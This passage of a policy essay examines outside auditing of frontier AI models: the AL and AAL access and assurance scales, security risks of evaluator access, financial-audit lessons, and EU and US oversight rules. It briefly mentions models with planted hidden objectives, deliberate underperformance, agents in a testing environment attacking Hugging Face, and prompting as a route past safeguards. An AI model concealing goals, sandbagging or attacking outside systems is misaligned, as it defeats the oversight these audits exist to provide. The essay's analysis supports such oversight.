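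A more flexible option is to put an AI agent inside the enclave, let it examine everything and have it write a short report. It could follow a lead through the activations, training data and monitoring logs without any person seeing them. But free text can easily contain trade secrets, so the developer would want to read the report before it left the enclave, and evaluators would again have to negotiate redactions. The agent would also have to be a good investigator, and the agents in AuditBench often ignored useful clues from their tools.

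Some leads come from talking to people. METR could ask Anthropic's employees about the company's internal figures, but an evaluator who sees only an enclave's output can't ask anyone why a number looks strange.

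## Proposed levels of access and what regulators may demand

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves whether an evaluator can question employees, search training data or only send prompts. In January 2026, two groups of researchers published scales for describing these arrangements. One scale grades the access an evaluator receives, from AL1 to AL3 ("access level"), and the other grades how much confidence an audit justifies, from AAL-1 to AAL-4 ("AI Assurance Level"). The names are easy to confuse, but an evaluation can rank high on one scale and low on the other.

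### What the evaluator receives: AL1 to AL3

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define the term exactly. Charnock and colleagues wrote their scale to fill this gap. The scale covers access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and each level includes everything in the one below.

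| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, earlier checkpoints, versions without safety training, chain of thought, filters the evaluator can switch off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, the developer's statements about its own test results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Settings for tools and data access, a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
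| AL3 | Activations, gradients, freer fine-tuning, the filters themselves | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

The Code accepts three standards of appropriate access, which it calls "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but say that meeting one of the standards doesn't necessarily satisfy the Code. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with much greater abilities, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. They consider AL2 feasible now because they expect it to create few serious security risks and think existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle them. Developers have also already given outsiders most of the kinds of access that make up AL2, though in separate projects.

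Outside evaluators, however, had only about one week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of the 20 business days in AL1. In a week, a team can run tests it already has, but it can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed. The level that corresponds to "best practice" was therefore well above what developers were doing.

The order of the levels is also debatable. In the exercises with planted objectives, searching the training data and fine-tuning the model helped more than reading activations. Evaluators can fine-tune the model at AL2, but they get detailed information about the training data only at AL3, after token probabilities. Charnock and colleagues allow developers to mix levels, and the exercises suggest that an evaluator looking for hidden goals should ask for the data first.

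### How much an audit can establish: AAL-1 to AAL-4

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask how wrong an auditor's conclusion could still be at each level. The auditor mostly relies on what the company says at the lowest level, and can rule out significant deception by the company at the highest.

| Level | Length and access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
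| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months. Prompts to several versions, written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that are hard to bring out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months. Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
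| AAL-3 | Years. White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Collusion, compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous. Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

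The scale grades audits of companies because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about its developer. An auditor may examine the public chatbot while a riskier version runs inside the company. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. An auditor also can't learn much about how well a company guards the weights from seeing that its public service is well protected. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in OpenAI's testing environment, which an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered.

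Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the first half of 2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't feasible in January. They estimated that AAL-3 would be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, assuming large investments began soon. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know the work well but also stand to do more of it if companies adopt the proposal.

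### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol on both scales

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol came close to AL1. OpenAI supplied the raw chain of thought and a version of the model without the usual safeguards, both of which AL1 requires. METR's list of what it received doesn't include earlier checkpoints or details of the filters, so the test probably didn't fully meet AL1.

METR's evaluation fits AAL-1 on the assurance scale because METR examined one model through an interface and could not check OpenAI's answers about events inside the company. Brundage and colleagues put METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models at the same level, and call that review one of the first AAL-1 audits.

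METR's assessment inside Anthropic shows why the AL and AAL scales can't replace each other. METR didn't test the unreleased models, so the AL scale, which starts from access to a model, hardly applies. METR spent 11 weeks on internal records and interviews, which are typical of AAL-2, but it didn't reach AAL-2 for the company as a whole because it studied one question and didn't reproduce Anthropic's tests. Conversely, an evaluator with the full weights of one model for six weeks would have AL3 access to that model but no way of knowing what else the company was training.

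### The risks of each kind of access

Developers want to know what they risk by giving outsiders more access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents a matrix of access and risk, drawn up for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. The researchers consulted 39 experts, and Google supported the project. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be significantly harder to cause without it. "Medium" means that the access helps, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix.

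| Access | Theft of the model | Working out how to rebuild it | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading weights and activations | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing weights and activations | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
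| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Permission to change a model is the most dangerous kind of access overall, but even ordinary prompting is rated "high" for the risk of helping people get past safeguards. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a project ends increase the risk at every level. Hurel and colleagues recommend two routine remedies, hardware security keys and accounts that expire automatically, along with contracts that require evaluators to destroy the data.

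The clearest example of research access going wrong is Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta gave it to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network. The leak supports the matrix's "high" rating for exposing weights, but it provides little evidence about the risk from an evaluator who works through a controlled tool. The matrix puts reading weights and reading activations in the same row, although someone who sees only activations can't simply copy the model. The ratings are expert judgements of what could happen, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real examples didn't involve evaluators.

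### Conditions for a trustworthy test

Deep access is of little use if the evaluator is afraid to report what it finds. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an alliance of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues describe it, the standard requires:

- enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation is about
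- payment that doesn't depend on the results
- disclosure of possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence

AEF-1 also recommends giving evaluators relevant information such as the system prompt, the developer's own test results and known vulnerabilities. It doesn't correspond to a fixed access level (AL), because how much access is enough depends on the question. An evaluator measuring how often a chatbot gives medical advice needs far less access than one looking for a hidden goal.

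AEF-1's rule on payment stops a company from withholding a fee after a bad result, but an evaluator may still soften its findings to get the next contract. Brundage and colleagues want to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 percent, which is hard to meet in frontier AI because there are so few companies. An auditor with six equal clients and no other work would get about 17 percent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues also propose public registers of auditors' interests, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that keep companies from shopping around for a less demanding auditor.

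*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, record every change they make to a test and how it affected the results, and check automated grading against human judgement. Keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that a model has already trained on them, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the test exactly. A second evaluator under the same confidentiality rules could repeat it. That would be a better check than publishing the questions, which would make them unreliable for testing the next model.

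To decide who is qualified to audit, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialities, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an accreditation. A government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

### Financial auditing and its failures

That body is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. In a financial audit, the company prepares its accounts, and an outside firm checks a sample of the entries against evidence and publishes an opinion. Investors never see most of the evidence, but they rely on the opinion because professional standards specify what the auditor must check, and regulators and courts can punish an auditor who doesn't.

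Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden enormous debts. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so objecting to Enron's accounts could have cost Andersen a consulting business larger than the audit. The new law barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor instead of the managers. An equivalent rule for AI would bar evaluators from also selling a developer help with making its models safer. That rule would have separated Goodfire's work for OpenAI from the other three pilots.

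These rules don't guarantee an honest result. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist, although EY had approved its accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that EY relied for several years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, without checking directly with the bank in Singapore. An AI evaluator who accepts a company's statement that it has no other dangerous models takes a similar risk. At AAL-3, auditors would check such a statement by accounting for the company's use of computing power. A cloud provider's records could provide independent confirmation, as the bank could have done for Wirecard's cash.

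Companies still pay their own auditors in finance, but there is good experimental evidence from another field against this arrangement. Esther Duflo and fellow economists studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show how much the payment mattered by itself. But AI developers could copy all of the changes by paying into a common fund that assigns evaluators. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026.

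Unlike accountants, who have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, AI auditors have no agreed rules for what counts as a dangerous tendency. The models they audit may also change within days, whereas a company's accounts for last year stay fixed. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state the model version and settings it covers, and lapse when either changes significantly.

### The developers' position

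The large developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set out their view in a 2025 report. It argues that outside assessments can complement internal ones but can't replace them, because a company's own staff know its systems best. In the Forum's view, outsiders can confirm that the developer did its tests properly, test its claims by other methods, or supply expertise and staff that it lacks, and the developer chooses when to involve them and how deeply.

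Much of the Forum's advice is sensible. It recommends repeating the developer's tests when a result is close to a danger threshold, which would have suited Anthropic's estimate that AI was making its research slightly less than twice as fast. The Forum is also right that few organisations can do this work well, and that tests sometimes cannot be repeated exactly without exposing secrets.

An evaluator that supplies extra staff is working for the developer, so the public shouldn't count its work as an independent check. A developer that decides when outsiders come in can invite them after it has settled on a release date. The report also leaves out wider audits of companies, which the AAL scale covers.

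### What EU law compels

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over developers of general-purpose models that no private evaluator has. The Commission acts through its AI Office and has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Chinese business outlet Yicai lists the main powers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). They work roughly as follows:

1. **Article 91** lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer.
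2. **Article 92** lets it evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough, or to investigate serious risks that could affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code.
3. **Article 93** lets it require the developer to fix a problem, or to restrict or withdraw the model.
4. **Article 101** lets it fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million.

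Article 92 does not specify a level of access. The phrase "other technical means" could cover activations or even weights, but the article mentions neither, and a developer might contest a demand for them.

Under Article 78, the Commission and anyone working for it must keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may demand only what is strictly necessary and must delete it once they no longer need it. A developer therefore can't refuse a valid demand just because the material is secret. But the confidentiality rule also means the public may learn very little from an official evaluation, as with the sealed evidence in New York.

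The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them but doesn't require them to use outsiders. The commitment to use outsiders comes from the Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues read the Code to mean that outside evaluators who monitor a released model should get its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They infer that evaluators need the same before release. Evaluators should also get the system prompt, training data and past test results where these are relevant to the risk. They admit that the Code is open to other readings, and a developer could argue for a narrower one.

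The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports more than 30 recipients and says that some requests concerned safety and others copyright. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI companies as the first test of enforcement. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *Global Rules After the Midterms* (2026). None of these reports mentions a compulsory evaluation under Article 92 or a fine.

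Staffing may be one reason for the slow start. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each company that reportedly received a request. The Commission also depends on others to tell it about problems. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The AI Office now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. An OpenAI engineer who isn't on the list of people allowed to talk to Apollo could use it.

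### The voluntary system in the United States

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government access leading models up to 30 days before release. That is about 21 business days, close to the minimum in the EU's Code. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, cites an August Axios report that the government won't publish which companies the framework covers, what criteria it uses or who the "trusted partners" with early access are. The results are also secret, and in November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

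Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that some test details could help attackers but argues that this can't justify hiding the definition of a covered model. He is right, because a definition gives an attacker nothing to use. His conclusion that such a framework is worse than none goes too far, since a secret test might still lead a developer to fix a serious flaw before release. But a secret test gives outsiders no reason to trust a model that passed, and they can't tell whether politics influenced the result.

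Companies are also under pressure to take part in the framework, although it is nominally voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. Competitors that saw this happen will be wary of declining a test. Export controls let the government block a model, but they don't give it a right to examine the weights or training data, which Article 92 arguably provides in Europe.

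A separate agreement, the White House accord of 29 September, provides for outside auditors. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it raises the possibility of later putting these steps into law. The task force that oversees it may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

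The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published the dates below (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
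| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping its promises |

Each company must hire its auditor a month before the deadline for having standards the auditor can check. The published terms set no deadline for finishing the audits and no level of access or assurance, so a company could apparently keep its promise with a three-week test through an API, or with something close to AAL-2. The companies also choose their own auditors, the arrangement that failed at Enron.

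### Leaks, costs and false comfort

Security is the most serious objection to deeper access. Each additional person who can see a model's internals is someone a spy can bribe or a hacker can impersonate. Charnock and colleagues reply that controlled interfaces and on-site work reduce these risks. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and to security firms they hire to attack their systems. Like enclaves, these safeguards protect the weights better than they protect training methods, which an evaluator can remember.

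But some of the most useful improvements expose hardly anything new, so security concerns can't explain why developers have been slow to offer them. Extending an evaluation from five business days to 20 gives the evaluator more time with the same model. A rule against firing an evaluator for a bad result exposes no secrets, and neither does letting a common fund choose the evaluator.

Cost matters more to small developers. An AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000 would take 6 to 12 percent of the yearly budget of a company that spends $5 million, but a negligible share of the budget of a company the size of OpenAI. Staff also have to set up the access and answer questions, and Charnock and colleagues suggest standard procedures and a single contact person to reduce this work. Brundage and colleagues confine their proposal to frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind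 the best. That exempts most small companies, but a small team that releases a very good model could still face the full cost. A public subsidy would be better than a weaker audit in that case.

For the largest companies, the shortage of auditors is a bigger problem than the price. All six signatories of the accord must hire an auditor by the same date, and experienced evaluators such as METR are small. Accounting and consulting firms could supply more people quickly, but few of them know how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

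A quick audit by people who don't know what to look for could do harm, because customers and politicians may take it as proof that a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues worry about audits becoming a "checkbox exercise", and they propose stating the level of assurance with every result. A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation through an API found no evidence that the model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That claim is properly limited, but a company can easily shorten it to "independently audited" in its advertising. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards, so it would be safer to call it a review and reserve "audit" for AAL-2 and above.
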